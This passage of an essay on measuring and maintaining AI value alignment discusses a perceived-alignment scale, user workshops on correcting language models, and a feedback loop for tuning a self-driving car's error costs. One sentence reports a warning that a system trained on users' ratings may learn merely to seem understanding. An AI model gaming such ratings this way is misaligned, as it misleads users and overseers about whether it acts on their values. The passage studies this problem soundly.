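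The researchers validated the scale by checking that its two-part structure held with new participants and that scores correlated with other measures as expected. Value manifestation correlated with trust at 0.64, with finding the technology creepy at −0.54, and with a general liking for technology at only 0.17. They also compared scenarios that should score differently. These included a car that waited for oncoming traffic before turning left and one that turned riskily, and a travel adviser that planned a cheap trip to London and one that planned a trip to London, Ontario, and ignored the budget.

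| Difference between the better and worse version | Car | Travel adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Value manifestation | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Value understanding | 0.24 | 0.45 |

These differences are in standard deviations, so 0.8 is large and 0.2 is small. People noticed when the system behaved badly, but the risky turn hardly reduced their sense that the car understood them. On a short, six-statement version of the scale, the difference in understanding between the two cars wasn't statistically significant.

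None of this shows that the scale measures actual agreement. Hegemann and colleagues chose which versions counted as better aligned, and didn't compare each participant's values with what the system did. A passenger in a hurry might have preferred the risky turn. The trip to Ontario looks more like incompetence than a difference in values. Participants could also easily see what both cars did, whereas it isn't obvious when software overlooks a pedestrian. A better test would first ask people how bad various mistakes are, then have them rate systems that follow their answers to different degrees, including in ways they can't see.

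The distinction would matter even more if developers trained systems on the scores, which Hegemann and colleagues propose studying. They warn that such a system may learn to seem understanding, and recommend adding measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression. I would use the scale to find out whether a system communicates badly, and the tests above to find out whether it acts on people's values.

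### What users could and couldn't change

Some misalignment appears only after release, when users may be the first to notice it. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) explored what users would want to do about it. Twelve people who used language models for research kept diaries of responses that didn't fit their needs. In four workshops of about three hours, they discussed which values were at stake and designed ways to intervene.

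Participants were good at spotting problems. One noticed that a request for publications on movements against slavery had returned mostly American material. Several could also make simple corrections, such as adding examples to a prompt or starting a new chat. Participants proposed a world map showing where an answer's sources came from, sliders for trading one value off against another, and buttons to mark a response as misunderstood.

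They found it much harder to turn a value into a working feature. Several proposals showed a slider or a button without specifying what it would change in the model. The researchers argue that existing techniques could make such controls work, but they didn't build any. They warn that users' input risks becoming "performative" if it isn't linked to the model's behaviour.

Some participants didn't want to correct the model and considered it reasonable not to use it. Arzberger and colleagues therefore want participation to be optional and developers to remain responsible for harm. People can opt out of using an AI research assistant, but a pedestrian can't choose whether to encounter self-driving cars.

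The workshops didn't cover perception systems, but the same division of labour seems right for them. A passenger can say that the car braked unnecessarily, but she can't be expected to know which of 30 confusion costs caused it, or whether the costs were the problem at all.

### A feedback loop for a perception system

Developers could collect such cases and make the corrections themselves.

1. **Log contested cases.** The car saves images in which a small change of ratio would change the report, the camera and another sensor disagree, or a person brakes when the software didn't. It also saves a random sample of ordinary images.
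2. **Collect verdicts.** Labellers first establish what was there. If the network gave a clearly visible pedestrian a probability of 0.1%, the developers need to fix the network. If the probabilities were sound but the trade-off seems wrong, they ask a panel that includes pedestrians and other drivers as well as passengers.
3. **Update.** The developers retrain or recalibrate the network in the first case and change the cost matrix in the second. They keep the old version so that they can go back to it.
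4. **Retest.** They repeat all the tests, using images that played no part in the update, before the new version reaches every car.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* points out that ordinary cost-based classifiers must always pick a class, even when they are uncertain. A moving car can't wait for people to judge an image, but it can act cautiously and save the image for them to judge later.

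The loop goes wrong if developers rely on complaints. Take the 300 patches again, and suppose the car starts with the ratio of 20. It brakes needlessly 270 times, and one passenger in ten complains, so the company receives 27 complaints. It lowers the ratio to 5. The car now overlooks 30 more people, but most of them get out of the way or never notice, and only one complains. Complaints have fallen from 27 to 1, but by the public's original standard the harm has risen from 270 to 600 (30 × 20). A randomly chosen panel would correct for this better than a complaints form, because it also includes people who don't complain.

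Missed pedestrians are hard to find even for a company that looks for them. If the camera software confidently labels a pedestrian as road, its log contains nothing unusual. Another sensor may detect the person, but it may also fail in the same fog, so people need to check the random sample too. The sample has to be large, because if they check 1,000 images and find no missed pedestrian, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000.

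### When to ask again

| Sign | Why the old answers may no longer fit |
|---|---|
| The cars move to a new city or country | People there may weigh misses against sudden stops differently |
| The system affects new people, such as residents of a care home on the route | The original survey may have included few people like them |
| The law or the dress code changes | Old verdicts apply the old rule |
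| Developers add a class, such as "child" | Nobody has rated mistakes that involve it |
| New verdicts on old cases differ from the original ones | Views may have changed, beyond the usual instability of people's answers |

When developers replace the network, they can usually keep people's judgments of how bad each error is, because missing a pedestrian is equally bad with any network. They then recalibrate and repeat the tests. But if people chose a setting by looking at the old network's results, developers need to ask them again.

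Developers could check whether they need to repeat the whole survey by putting a few of the original questions to a hundred people in the new city and running the answers through the sensitivity test. If the ratio is 15 instead of 20, the threshold rises only from 4.8% to 6.3%, and they can keep the old ratio if few patches fall between those two thresholds. If the ratio is 5, they should run the full survey before the cars arrive.
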